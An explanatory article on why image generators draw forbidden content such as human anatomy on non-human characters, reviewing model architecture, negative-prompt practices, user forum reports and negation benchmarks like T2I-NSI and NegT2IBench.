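# Why image generators add human anatomy when told not to

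## What happens when an image generator is told to leave something out?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. Users mostly describe what they want to see, but sometimes they also name something they don't want. The models are much less reliable at leaving things out than at including them.

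In a made-up but ordinary example, someone designing a fantasy character types "a female lizard warrior, no human features". The generator produces a picture with green scales, a tail and a sword. The picture also shows breasts, long hair and something close to a woman's face, even though the prompt ruled out human features.

Two separate faults produced that picture. The word "female" brought in features of a human body, and the exclusion was too weak to remove them.

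### How a sentence becomes a picture

Most well-known image generators are diffusion models, which developers train on a very large collection of captioned images. Software adds random noise to an image, and the network must predict the noise from the noisy image and its caption. If the caption contains "lizard", for example, the image probably shows scales. Over many rounds, the network learns what usually appears in images whose captions contain a given word. It cannot distinguish the features that belong to the word's meaning from those that just often appear in the same images. A link formed because a word and a visual feature often occur together in training is called a learned association.

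Removing noise from full-size images takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind the Stable Diffusion models, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues reduced the computation by first compressing each image into a much smaller grid of numbers. The model removes noise from that grid, and a decoder then expands the finished grid into a picture.

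The text encoder first turns the lizard prompt into numbers that the image part of the generator can use. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) explains that the encoder in Stable Diffusion is typically CLIP, a network. Its developers had already trained it to match images with captions. CLIP outputs embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a word or a text inside the model. It converts "no" into numbers the same way it converts "lizard" and "warrior". Nothing in this design separates things to draw from things to avoid, so the exclusion can affect the image only through the embeddings.

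The generator then draws the image, starting from a grid of random noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise, the software subtracts some of it, and the slightly cleaner grid goes back into the network. The number of steps varies a lot between models. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested each model at its usual setting, and those settings ranged from 4 to 50 steps.

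The prompt enters this loop through cross-attention, the step in which each region of the picture draws information from the words of the prompt. It does so in learned proportions, which determine which parts of the prompt influence which regions, according to the survey *From Noise to Nuance* (2024). Plotting the proportions for one word over the picture gives a map of that word's influence. For a prompt with a cat and a bird, *A-STAR* (2023) shows the map for "cat" falling on the cat and the map for "bird" on the bird. In the lizard picture, the patch that is turning into a chest can draw on "female" and "warrior" as well as "lizard" at every step.

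Many newer models combine CLIP with a second encoder, T5, and several use a full language model as the text encoder. Qwen-Image, an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a language model that handles both text and pictures. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives one reason for this choice, which is that the language model's text and visual representations are already aligned, while a text-only model cannot offer this. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement with a later language model, and *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar one. In these designs, text and image also pass through shared attention layers, which replace cross-attention.

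A language model may represent "no human features" better than CLIP does, but the image part of the generator still has to use that representation to leave the features out, and this can fail even with a strong encoder. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which a later Qwen-Image model drew the solitary acacia tree that the prompt had excluded.

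Other recent systems produce a picture in sequence, much as a chatbot produces text. A tokenizer converts images into strings of discrete codes, called tokens, and a network learns to predict the next one. *ARM* (2026) and *OmniGen-AR* (2026) both work this way, and *OmniGen-AR* uses a single network to process the tokens of the prompt and the picture. According to OpenAI (2025), GPT-4o's image generation is autoregressive, meaning that it produces a sequence piece by piece, whereas the company's DALL·E model used diffusion. A system can also combine the two approaches. The newsletter Interconnects reported that the best outside guess was that GPT-4o generates a first version in patches, which a diffusion model then finishes.

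Before any of this, some products pass the user's prompt to a language model that rewrites it, and the image model receives only the rewritten version. Google's Imagen models do this by default, as Google Cloud's *Omit content using a negative prompt* documents. An exclusion could be lost or garbled in the rewrite. According to Interconnects, this gap between rewriter and generator made it harder to trace failures such as an elephant in a picture whose prompt had asked for none.

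### Negated prompts and negative prompts

Users can tell an image generator to leave something out in two ways, which have confusingly similar names. A negated prompt states the exclusion in ordinary words within the description, as in "a female lizard warrior, no human features" or "a desk without a lamp", an example from Gautam and colleagues. A negative prompt is a separate input that lists the unwanted content. The user would type "a female lizard warrior" in the main box and "breasts, hair, human face" in the other one.

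A negative prompt names the things to leave out, without a word like "no", and the software steers the picture away from them. It usually does this through classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that exaggerates the difference between two of the model's predictions. The model doesn't need to understand negation for this to work, so a correct picture made with a negative prompt isn't evidence that the model can follow an exclusion written in a sentence. For this reason, Elfatairy and colleagues exclude negative prompts when they measure negation.

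Companies that offer a separate input for exclusions tend to advise against writing them in the main prompt. Google Cloud warns that a model given the prompt "a rainy city street at night with no people" may treat "people" as something to include, and recommends moving the word to the negative prompt. *No*, Midjourney's help page for its exclusion setting, lists "still life gouache painting without any fruit" as a bad prompt and gives a good version that ends in "--no fruit, apple, pear".

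Whether a user has this option depends on the product. Many interfaces for diffusion models include a negative-prompt field, and Midjourney has its "--no" setting. Several of the current leading models have nothing of the sort:

| Model | Separate negative prompt? | What the maker suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Yes, through "--no" | List the unwanted things after "--no" |
| Google's Imagen | In some versions | Put the unwanted thing in the negative prompt |
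| Google's Gemini image models | None in the standard request | Describe the scene without the unwanted thing |
| FLUX.2 | No | Describe exactly what should be visible |
| GPT-Image-2.6 | None among the listed settings | State exclusions in the prompt |

Google's image models illustrate a move away from negative prompts. *ImagenGenerationConfig interface*, a reference page from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, notes that one of Google's programming interfaces dropped the negative-prompt field for Imagen versions after a certain Imagen 3 release. Firebase has since deprecated every Imagen model, with shutdown from June 2026 at the earliest, and directs developers to the Gemini image models, known as Nano Banana. A request to those models carries a single text instruction. In early 2026, Bowers observed in *How do I write a good negative prompt?*, a help page for an advertising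 tool, that many of the best image models did not support negative prompts, though some still did.

Without the second input, users have to rely on the wording of the prompt, and the companies that make the generators disagree about how to write it. Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation best practices* advises against writing "no cars" and suggests describing an empty, deserted street instead. Black Forest Labs' *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?* gives nearly the same advice about "no people". But OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* tells users to state exclusions, such as unwanted text, logos or watermarks, and its sample prompts often do. Google does not always follow its own advice, since a sample prompt in its *Nano Banana image generation* ends with "No text."

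A female lizard without a woman's body is harder to ask for than a street without people. A user can ask for an "empty street", which doesn't mention people, but English has no similar phrase for the lizard. The user has to describe its chest, head and skin one by one, or write the exclusion, which the generator may not follow.

### Two faults in one picture

The first fault occurs even when the prompt excludes nothing. The prompt "a female lizard warrior" may produce breasts and hair because the model has learned to associate "female" with women's bodies. Users of these tools know the effect well. Prompt FAQs, a guide for Midjourney users, calls it "visual baggage" and gives the examples of unicorns bringing horns and cowboys bringing hats. Users usually welcome the cowboy's hat, but they notice breasts and hair on a lizard because they are wrong for the animal.

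The second fault is under-suppression, in which the exclusion fails to remove some or all of the forbidden feature that the association added. The two faults may well have different causes. A collection of captioned photographs can strongly associate "female" with women and still contain almost no examples of how "no" should change a picture. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of how image models handle logic, reports that explicit negations are almost entirely missing from training data.

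*Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest illustration of how the faults work together. A prompt for a bakery without bread often produces bread anyway, while a prompt for a room without bread usually leaves it out. The exclusion is the same in both prompts, but bread is more closely associated with a bakery than with a room. Park and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in separating the excluded object from the rest of the scene in the embeddings. On this view, "female" is hard to separate from a woman's body in the same way that "bakery" is hard to separate from bread.

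The comparison has a weakness, though, because an exclusion can succeed by accident. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that cups rarely fly, so "a cup that is not flying" will usually produce a correct picture even if the word "not" has no effect. Most rooms likewise contain no bread. The failure shows up when the association is strong, but the picture of a room without bread may show either that exclusions work when the association is weak or only that there was little to exclude.

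A user could pull the two faults apart with three prompts, each run many times:

- "a lizard warrior"
- "a female lizard warrior"
- "a female lizard warrior, no human features"

If breasts and hair are rare with the first prompt and common with the second, the word "female" is responsible. If they are about as common with the third prompt as with the second, the exclusion had no effect. They could also be more common with the third prompt than with the second, because it adds the word "human". Google Cloud's warning about the rainy street describes this effect.

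Gautam and colleagues found practically no cases in which a model inverted an instruction, for example by leaving out a lamp when asked for one and drawing it when told not to. Such a failure would be very odd, and its absence is good evidence that models do not swap the meanings of "with" and "without". But it is little evidence about whether instructions backfire, meaning that forbidding a lamp makes one more likely to appear than not mentioning it. The test compared only prompts that ask for a thing with prompts that forbid it, and detecting backfiring would also take a prompt that never mentions the lamp.

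### What counts as a human feature?

Part of the trouble is that the lizard prompt asks for human features while forbidding them. A warrior who stands upright and holds a sword has a human posture, shoulders, and hands that can grip a hilt. Any armour she wears will be shaped like armour for people. Read strictly, "no human features" rules out most of this, so a model that followed it exactly might produce an ordinary lizard on a rock, which few users would consider a success.

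It is sensible to read the stance and the hands as part of "warrior" and the exclusion as covering breasts, hair and a woman's face. A human illustrator would probably read the request this way without asking. But this is still an interpretation, and two people checking the same picture could disagree about whether a narrow waist or full lips should have been left out.

The word "female" adds another difficulty, because the user wants a female character without any of the signs by which most viewers would recognise one. In many real lizard species the sexes look much alike to a casual eye, so basing the character on a real lizard would help little. A picture of a plain, flat-chested lizard warrior would meet the request, but nobody could tell from looking at it whether the word "female" had affected the image.

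## Which cases of unwanted human anatomy are on record?

The female lizard warrior is a made-up example, but users have reported similar real pictures in forum threads, a few news stories and one small academic study. The lizard prompt combines a non-human character, the word "female" and an explicit exclusion. No report has all three, and some have none. In most cases, one user posted a picture or two and didn't run the same prompt many times, so the reports can show that something happened but not how often it happens.

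### Anatomy nobody asked for

The nearest match comes from EN World, a forum for Dungeons & Dragons players. In October 2023, a user who wanted a picture of a lizardfolk rogue (a thief from the game's species of upright reptiles) complained that the generator kept adding hair and breasts, even though the prompts named no gender. The thread, *D&D General AI Art for D&D*, also appears under the title *D&D General DALL·E 3 does amazing D&D art*, so the tool was very probably OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The user had written the prompts for an earlier version, which had apparently made the same mistake.

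If that's right, an image generator can give a lizard breasts even when the prompt doesn't include the word "female". But something else in the prompt may have caused them. The user suspected the word "tribal" and wondered about adding "androgynous". The post doesn't include the prompt, so nobody else can check either idea.

Another user posted a lizard in the same thread that day and did share a prompt, which was for a muscular lizardfolk warrior modelled on a Komodo dragon. After some reworking in GPT-4, a lizard figure had nipples, which real lizards lack, and an extra tail growing out of its arm. The nipples may have come from a learned association with muscular chests. That doesn't explain the tail, so at least some of the errors were probably ordinary rendering mistakes.

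The unwanted anatomy isn't always a woman's. In *Frustratred, I need pointers please?*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, Dragonaile described trying to make an upright cartoon dog based on a long-haired pet that had died. The prompts, which Gemini's chatbot had suggested, produced pictures with short hair and human chest muscles. Dragonaile spent an hour trying to remove the muscles and lengthen the hair, without success. Someone replied with a longer prompt that forbids human muscles but also describes a flat, furry chest, and claimed that this kind of wording solves the problem.

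In other reports, the unwanted anatomy is nudity in pictures of people. In 2023 the journalist Hannah Rooke tried Photo AI, a service that makes new photographs of a person from uploaded ones. She writes in Digital Camera World's *We need to address AI's obsession with boobs* that she uploaded 30 pictures of herself fully clothed, mostly of her face. When she asked for a set showing her at the Taj Mahal in a blue yoga outfit, one of the results showed her topless.

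The article gives two accounts of what Rooke asked for. She writes that she chose settings she hoped would give tame results. But when the magazine contacted Photo AI's founder, Pieter Levels, it asked how the picture could have come from a prompt "that specified no nudity". This could mean that she typed an exclusion and the generator failed to follow it, or only that she didn't mention nudity and the generator added it. The second reading seems more likely, because Levels replied that the service bans prompts such as "nude" and "naked", which would make an exclusion awkward to type. He blamed the picture on a Google filter that had failed to catch it.

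*Yikes! ChatGPT Images*, an undated blog post by mguhlin, who works in education, describes a book cover made with ChatGPT Images 2.0. The blogger published the whole prompt, which asks for Panamanian historical figures, with Indigenous people on the right side, and doesn't mention clothing. The cover included a bare-chested Indigenous woman, whom the blogger noticed only after sending the picture to strangers. A second attempt with more specific directions produced an acceptable cover, so the model seems to have followed the correction in this case.

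One case that reached the news is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it involved filling in a missing part of a photograph rather than following a description. In early 2024 the Australian broadcaster Nine showed an altered photograph of the politician Georgie Purcell. According to TV Tonight's *Were AI tools to blame in Nine photo error after all* (2024), she complained that someone had changed her body and outfit. Nine blamed automation in Photoshop, but in B&T's *Any changes would have required human intervention* Adobe replied that a person must have approved the change. TJ Thomson, a lecturer at RMIT University, explained that Photoshop extends the dress when the photograph shows Purcell down to the hips. With a tighter crop, the software has to invent more of the body and can plausibly produce a bare midriff.

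The other case is from August 2025. The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) describes how a reporter typed "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys" into Grok Imagine, xAI's generator. She picked a clothed picture, chose the "spicy" preset to animate it, and got a topless video. Her prompt didn't mention nudity, but choosing a preset called "spicy" is close to requesting it, even though some of her other spicy clips stayed clothed. BBC News' *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos* reports that the BBC could not independently verify the results.

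### Adding the word "female"

A second EN World user came closer to running an experiment. Around Easter 2024 this user was designing tabaxi, the cat people of Dungeons & Dragons, and asked in *D&D General AI Art for D&D* for a prompt that would put a cat's head on a female body. The tool, which the user didn't name, had no trouble with males. The user linked to pictures of both kinds, with their prompts, and three animals appear on both sides:

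| Animal | Prompt for the male figure | Prompt for the female figure | Female result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | "aztec warrior leopard, standing in the jungle, wearing a black cape" | "female aztec warrior leopard, standing in the jungle, wearing a black cape" | Not what the user wanted |
| Panther | "aztec warrior panther, standing in the jungle, wearing a burgundy cape" | "female aztec warrior panther, standing in the jungle, wearing a black cape" | Not what the user wanted |
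| Tiger | "Aztec warrior tiger, whole body covered in tiger fur with clawed hands" | "female aztec warrior tiger, standing in the jungle, wearing a black cape" | "close but not quite" |

All of these prompts continue with style phrases such as "golden outlines", but the thread cuts them off before the end. In the visible text, the leopard prompts are the only pair that differs just by the word "female". The panther prompts describe different capes, and the male tiger's prompt specifies fur over the whole body while the female's does not. None of the male prompts in the table contain the word "male", but the tool apparently drew a male leopard warrior without it, or at least one that the user took for male.

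The user doesn't describe the failed pictures, but the complaint suggests that the women had human heads. If so, "female" affected more than the chest, and the character lost its species. The tiger is an exception, since nearly the same wording almost worked. Two further attempts don't count as evidence, because their prompts specified a woman with a panther's head and a panther with a woman's body.

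The tool's content filter is another possible explanation, but a filter that refuses a prompt returns no picture, and the first user had pictures to link to. That user did complain of a "block", and a second user warned that "feminine", "lithe" and "athletic" set off the filter. The second user also recommended writing "anthropomorphic female [animal] woman", and reported that this usually works.

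Rooke's article recounts a rougher comparison involving a person. In 2022, an avatar app gave Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, sexualised portraits of herself. When she tried again and told the app that she was male, the portraits looked far more professional. Much as in the leopard pair, one setting changed while the subject stayed the same, but this comparison concerns clothing and pose, not species.

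More recent reports from the same forum are mixed. In February 2026 a user in *D&D General AI Art for D&D* asked for "a Marilith", a demon with a woman's upper body, six arms and the lower body of a snake. The model, which the user didn't name, drew a woman with blue skin, horns and spiky armour. The user then described the anatomy in detail, but still needed about 40 images to get a satisfactory one. The model probably hadn't learned the creature well enough, and drew a decorated human figure instead. Another user in the same exchange asked Nano Banana Pro, one of Google's Gemini image models, for a tabaxi wizard with a caracal's fur, and was very pleased with the result. But the prompt called the wizard "he", so the result doesn't show what the model would have drawn for "she".

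Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of gendered prompts for non-human characters, along the lines of the three lizard prompts. One of the nearest studies, *Owls are wise and foxes are unfaithful* (Aman, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), tested whether DALL-E reproduces cultural stereotypes about animals and found that it often does, but those stereotypes concern character, such as the wise owl.

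*Neutrality Bites* (2026) covers gender and animals, but in written stories. Six language models completed 23,800 stories about animals that behave like people. In 57.2% of them, the animal had no gender or was an "it". When the animal had a gender, it was masculine 95% of the time, and only 513 stories had a feminine animal. If image models follow a similar pattern, an animal warrior prompted without a gender word would usually come out neutral or male. That fits the Aztec prompts but fits poorly with the lizardfolk rogue, who got breasts without any such word. The comparison is limited, though, because a story can call a lizard "it" throughout, while a picture has to give it some kind of chest.

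### Requests that changed nothing

Several users on Adobe's forums have complained that asking for smaller breasts had no effect. *Female body types very limited* (2024), posted in June, reports that any woman in a bikini came out with very large breasts, and that adding "flat chest", "small chest" or "small top" made no difference. A second user reported the same problem in October and found Midjourney much better. *Smaller chest request* (Sara 2023, 2025), a September post about Adobe's Firefly generator, reports that "flatter chest please" also had no effect.

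"Flat chest" describes what should be in the picture, not what to leave out, so a model could ignore it even if it handled the word "no" perfectly. The users couldn't write a direct exclusion, the most obvious way to ask for a less sexual picture, because Adobe's filter against sexual pictures rejects the word "breast". These reports are therefore good examples of a strong association between women and a certain body shape, but poor evidence about negation.

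In a March 2025 exchange about Adobe Express, Adobe's simpler design tool, karen_3526 (2025, *Learning bias?*) described uploading a picture of a fully clothed blonde angel to get a brunette with slightly darker skin. The first results were male angels. When she specified a female angel, she got four pictures she otherwise liked, but all had half-exposed breasts. She added "suitable for young children" and said the results "were exactly the same". The phrase doesn't name anything to leave out, so the model would have had to infer that it concerned the neckline.

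A volunteer expert on the forum then tried her prompt with her reference picture and got different results. This was the only Adobe complaint that anyone tried to reproduce. The expert wasn't sure which settings she had used, so the different results don't refute her account.

In *Female Superhero Images are super focused on women's chests, hips, etc*, posted the same month as Sara 2023's post, amanda_5480 (2025) reported trouble with a seventh-grade science project. The pupils reworded their prompts to get more suitable superheroes, and the pictures got worse. She doesn't quote the prompts. The new wording may have drawn attention to the body, but the worse pictures could equally have been bad luck.

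The clearest case of an explicit exclusion in the Adobe forums concerns men. In *Image Generation*, a thread about the company's generators producing only bearded men, a user complained in December 2024 of having to add more and more corrections. The prompt had grown to include "without beard", "without facial hair" and, more than once, "clean-shaven". Unlike "flat chest", "without beard" is a negated prompt. "Clean-shaven" asks for the same thing without a negative, so the word "without" can't be the only problem.

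### Ten artists and Stable Diffusion 3

*Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation* (de Groote and Riccio, 2026) records what ten artists and creative workers typed at each step, which forum users rarely do. The participants were six women and four men of seven nationalities. Each chose a subject that they expected an image model to stereotype or censor, and described the ideal picture. They then used Stable Diffusion 3 on a third-party website to make at most ten images each, thinking aloud while a researcher took notes, and were interviewed afterwards. The website couldn't refine an earlier picture, so participants had to make every correction by writing a new prompt.

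An Argentinian artist tried to generate a picture of a gay man. His first prompt, which gave only an age and a "city life-style", produced a muscular man with a bare torso. When he asked for other body types, the pictures showed more nudity. He then placed the man on a street, assuming that people there wear clothes, but this also failed. Next he asked for a "fully clothed" man from Ecuador, over thirty-five and "without a healthy body", and still got nudity. He finally got a clothed man by setting the picture in the mountains in winter.

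De Groote and Riccio conclude that the model's association between gay men and sexualised bodies is strong enough to override direct instructions. The sequence supports this fairly well, since "fully clothed" is about as direct as an instruction can be. In further support, another participant found that "Two gay males kissing" produced nudity and magazine-style bodies, while "Two straight people kissing" produced clothed people.

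But "without a healthy body" describes an unflattering trait, which may have made nudity more likely despite "fully clothed" in the same sentence. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, a model whose developers had trained it only on images marked as safe for work. Sixty women and non-binary people rated 1,200 pictures of people, with three raters per picture. None of the prompts asked for nudity, but about 22% of the ratings fell in the more explicit half of a six-point scale. Pictures of women from neutral prompts got the lowest ratings, while prompts with unflattering traits, such as "frizzy hair", led to more explicit ratings whatever the gender.

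The study by Dinkar and colleagues is also evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that any mention of a woman produces a sexualised body. In these two models, whether a human figure was sexualised depended heavily on the other words in the prompt. It is unknown whether the same is true for a lizard.

Several of the ten artists wrote exclusions. An Italian woman from the games industry kept getting attractive white women with glasses when she asked for a female AI researcher. She tried "No glasses", "No white person" and "No pretty face", but these features stayed. De Groote and Riccio report that participants put some exclusions in the main prompt and others in the website's separate negative-prompt field. They don't say which went where, so we can't tell which of these failures involved a negated prompt.

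The study shows how a stubborn association appears to users and includes the prompts, but it doesn't report how often the problem occurs. The ten participants chose subjects they expected to cause problems, and they used one model through one website.

### How far to trust a single report

Image generators start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. If an unwanted feature appears in one picture out of five, a user who makes four pictures has a 59% chance of seeing it at least once and may conclude that the tool always adds it. Retries can be just as misleading. If an exclusion cuts the rate from 80% to 40%, two in five users who try it once will still report that it did nothing.

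People also post failures more readily than successes, and they rarely start a thread about a lizard that correctly came out with a flat chest. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how often the error occurs, which only tests with many prompts can measure.

A bug report shows how little it would take to make such complaints more useful. Unity's *Negative Prompt does not exclude features from generated images* names the exact version of the game-development company's image tool and lists the steps, which are to enter "Cat" as the prompt and "Ears" as the negative prompt. Anyone can repeat this and look for ears. Unity confirmed the behaviour and closed the report as "By Design". The reports of unwanted human anatomy mostly fall short of that standard:

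| Case | Are the prompts public? | Did anyone else try it? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizardfolk rogue, DALL·E 3, 2023 | No | No | Anatomy added unasked |
| Topless portrait, Photo AI, 2023 | Described, not quoted | No | Added unasked, or exclusion ignored |
| Aztec cat warriors, unnamed tool, 2024 | Most of each prompt | No | "Female" changed the species |
| Woman in a bikini, Adobe, 2024 | A few phrases | A second user had the same problem | Description ignored |
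| Bearded man, Adobe, 2024 | Most of one prompt | Not with this prompt | Exclusion ignored |
| Angel, Adobe Express, 2025 | Yes | Yes, with different results | Indirect request ignored |
| Book cover, ChatGPT Images 2.0, undated | Yes | No | Anatomy added unasked |
| Gay man, Stable Diffusion 3, 2026 | Yes | No | Request for clothing ignored |

The Aztec prompts are the most useful cases for understanding the female lizard, because they include a comparison and involve an animal. However, they are more than two years old, and image models have changed a lot since then. None of the cases involves GPT-Image-2.6 or FLUX.2, and the one recent cat person from a Gemini model was male and came out well. No report here shows a current model turning a female leopard into a woman, though one still might.

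## How often do image models draw what the prompt forbids?

The rate varies a lot between models. Gautam and colleagues found that people could still see the forbidden thing in 87.3% of the pictures they checked from two downloadable models. But in one test in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 drew the forbidden thing only 14% of the time. The two studies used different prompts and ways of checking the pictures. The way of checking matters a lot because it is hard to measure whether something is absent.

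### Rooms with elephants

The best-known test is a single request for a room without an elephant. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, credits the example to a LinkedIn user called Denis O. in *There Must be Some Misunderstanding*, and concedes that image models don't always draw the elephant. The user who started *Why Can't ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, also found that the prompt sometimes works. Another user in the thread asked for a room without a bear rug and got a bear and a rug.

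In a March 2025 comment on *Another elephant in the room*, a reader of the linguistics blog Language Log describes how Microsoft's Copilot drew a room with a tiny elephant in the middle. After the reader complained, Copilot returned a message promising a truly empty room and a new picture with a bigger elephant.

Elephants don't normally appear in images of ordinary rooms, so the word "elephant" in the prompt probably caused the model to draw one, which would mean that the exclusion backfired. Bread in a bakery is weaker evidence because it appears there whether or not the prompt mentions it. These posts don't include the number of successful attempts.

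For *Negation Blindness in Large Language Models* (2024), Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues ran five English prompts five times each through GPT-4, Gemini and Copilot. "An elephant with no tusks" failed in 14 of 15 pictures, "a market with no car" in 8, and "a car with no dog on top" in 9. The last result is the oddest, because cars hardly ever have dogs on top. The samples are tiny. The failure rates are also probably higher than for exclusions in general, because Nadeem and colleagues tried various prompts first and kept the most promising ones.

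*Relations, Negations, and Numbers* (Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman, 2024) reports four experiments in which 178 people judged pictures. One experiment tested negation in DALL·E 3 with prompts for "something that is not a" knife, potato, spoon, frog, sheep or snail. Raters saw 18 pictures for each prompt and clicked on the ones that matched it.

ChatGPT normally rewrites a prompt before DALL·E 3 receives it. When Conwell and colleagues told ChatGPT not to, raters accepted an average of 12.3% of the pictures, compared with 40.7% with rewriting. About 13% of the rewritten prompts replaced the forbidden thing with something else, such as an apple for a potato, and Conwell and colleagues expect these prompts to work almost every time. Another 71% still named the forbidden thing but also suggested other objects, and these seemed to fail more often than not.

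The 12.3% figure is probably close to a worst case. The prompt "something that is not a snail" mentions nothing to draw except a snail, while the lizard prompt describes a lizard the model can draw.

### Asking for a thing, then forbidding it

Gautam and colleagues built a much larger test called T2I-NSI. Each item is a pair of prompts, one that asks for something and one that forbids it. In one pair, the prompts begin "An ambulance is on the road" and "There is not an ambulance on the road", and both describe the same rural highway. A language model wrote the 759,869 pairs from a catalogue of 5,082 objects.

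The team ran about 152,000 of these pairs through each of three open models, which anyone can download: a small version of FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They also tested three commercial models on a separate set of up to 1,200 pairs. Where the model allowed it, both pictures in a pair started from the same random noise, so only the wording differed.

Three programs then look for the ambulance in both pictures. One is CLIP, another answers questions about images, and the third detects objects. Each gives a number from 0 to 1 for how confident it is that the ambulance is there, and the middle of the three numbers becomes the picture's presence value. The score for the pair is a subtraction:

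score = presence when the prompt asks for the thing − presence when the prompt forbids it

If the ambulance gets 0.9 in the first picture and 0.1 in the second, the pair scores 0.8. If it gets 0.9 in both, the pair scores 0. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that drew ambulances only when told not to would score −1.

The scores are very low. The open models scored between 0.020 and 0.038, while GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored 0.090. Midjourney v7 scored 0.027, about the same as the open models, but on a smaller test that used only sentences with words such as "no" and "not". When Gautam and colleagues gave the open models the same prompts as GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-1.5 scored about 3.5 times the open models' average.

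A score near 0 could mean that the model always draws the ambulance or that it never does. To tell these apart, Gautam and colleagues gave each pair one of six labels, counting a presence value of at least 0.7 as high and a value of at most 0.3 as low:

| Label | Presence when asked for | Presence when forbidden | FLUX.2 | GPT-Image-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | High | Low | 0.29% | 1.58% |
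| Always present | High | High | 15.50% | 11.42% |
| Partly suppressed | High | In between | 12.09% | 24.83% |
| Always absent | Low | Low | 0.31% | 0.00% |
| Inverse | Low | High | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Weakly rendered | Below 0.7, and no other label fits | Any | 71.81% | 62.17% |

The wording of the exclusion also mattered. All three open models did best when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", and worst with plain exclusions such as "no streetlights". FLUX.2 scored 0.058 with opposites and 0.027 with plain exclusions. "No human features" is a plain exclusion, so it belongs to the type the models handled worst, although the gap may partly reflect what the three checking programs are good at recognising.

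### Why most pairs get no clear label

FLUX.2 almost certainly follows an exclusion more often than the 0.29% shown in the table. Gautam and colleagues had nine people judge 300 pairs from each of two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, and compared their answers with the software's. People counted 6.2% of the pairs as successes, while the software counted 0.5%.

CLIP causes much of the trouble because its confidence mostly stays between 0.58 and 0.63, whether or not the object is in the picture. If the question-answering program is sure there is an ambulance and the object detector finds none, CLIP's score falls between theirs and becomes the result. A score of about 0.6 is too low to count the ambulance as present and too high to count it as absent.

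A pair therefore counts as a success only if the other two programs agree first that the ambulance is there and then that it is gone. This rarely happens, because the detector's average confidence barely changed between the two kinds of prompt. Pairs that fail the first step are labelled "weakly rendered", even when a person can clearly see the ambulance. They still count towards the model's overall score and pull it towards zero.

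The software misses failures too. Of 502 pairs that it had labelled partly suppressed or weakly rendered, people called 283 "always present". The labels also depend heavily on cut-offs that the team set by hand. With other cut-offs, the share of pairs in those two categories ranged from 10% to 97%.

The finding that the forbidden thing stayed visible in 87.3% of the negated pictures is much more solid. That figure comes from human raters, and the software's figure was nearly the same, at 85.3%. The raters sometimes disagreed, and one group of three used the rating scale inconsistently, but that could hardly turn a rate this high into a low one. But the human check didn't include any commercial models, so nobody knows how far the software underrates GPT-Image-1.5.

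### Cups that should not be red

T2I-NSI mixes many kinds of exclusion. NegT2IBench, by Elfatairy and colleagues, covers a narrower kind, in which the image must include an object but exclude one of its properties or its relation to another object. For example, an image of "a non-red cup" must still show a cup. This is closer to the lizard prompt, where the user wants the character without breasts.

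Requiring the requested object to appear keeps a model from passing by leaving it out. If the prompt asks for "a non-wooden bench", a check that looks only for wooden benches would pass a picture with no bench. A close-up of the lizard's face would likewise pass a check for breasts, because the chest is out of frame.

Accidental success, as with the cup that isn't flying, is harder to rule out. Elfatairy and colleagues used a language model to pick properties that each object could plausibly have. This makes accidental success rarer but can't eliminate it, since a model that ignores "non-red" will still draw many white cups.

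The benchmark has 4,800 prompts about 79 kinds of object. Each prompt contains up to two things that must be true of the picture and up to two that must not. The prompts cover colour, material, direction, distance, relative size and depth. Eleven models made four pictures for each prompt, 211,200 in total. The results for prompts with a single requirement show how differently models handle the two kinds:

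| Model | Correct when the prompt asks for one thing | Correct when the prompt forbids one thing |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% |

Nine of the eleven models did worse when the prompt forbade something. The two exceptions were both versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model, and one of them used a text encoder retrained to handle negation. Their better results with exclusions don't show much skill, because a model that places objects at random will often fail when the prompt asks for a backpack to the left of a fork, and often pass when the prompt forbids that arrangement.

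Accuracy fell most for colour. Averaged over the models, 85.0% of pictures were correct when the prompt specified a colour, but only 31.3% were correct when it excluded one. If the models had treated "non-red" as "red", at most 15% would have been correct, because a cup can't be scored as both red and not red. The "non-" therefore had some effect, but usually not enough to produce a correct picture.

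A prompt for "a cup", with no colour mentioned, would probably have produced cups that aren't red well over 31.3% of the time, since most cups aren't red. If so, forbidding a colour makes it more likely to appear than not mentioning it. Elfatairy and colleagues leave that control prompt for future work.

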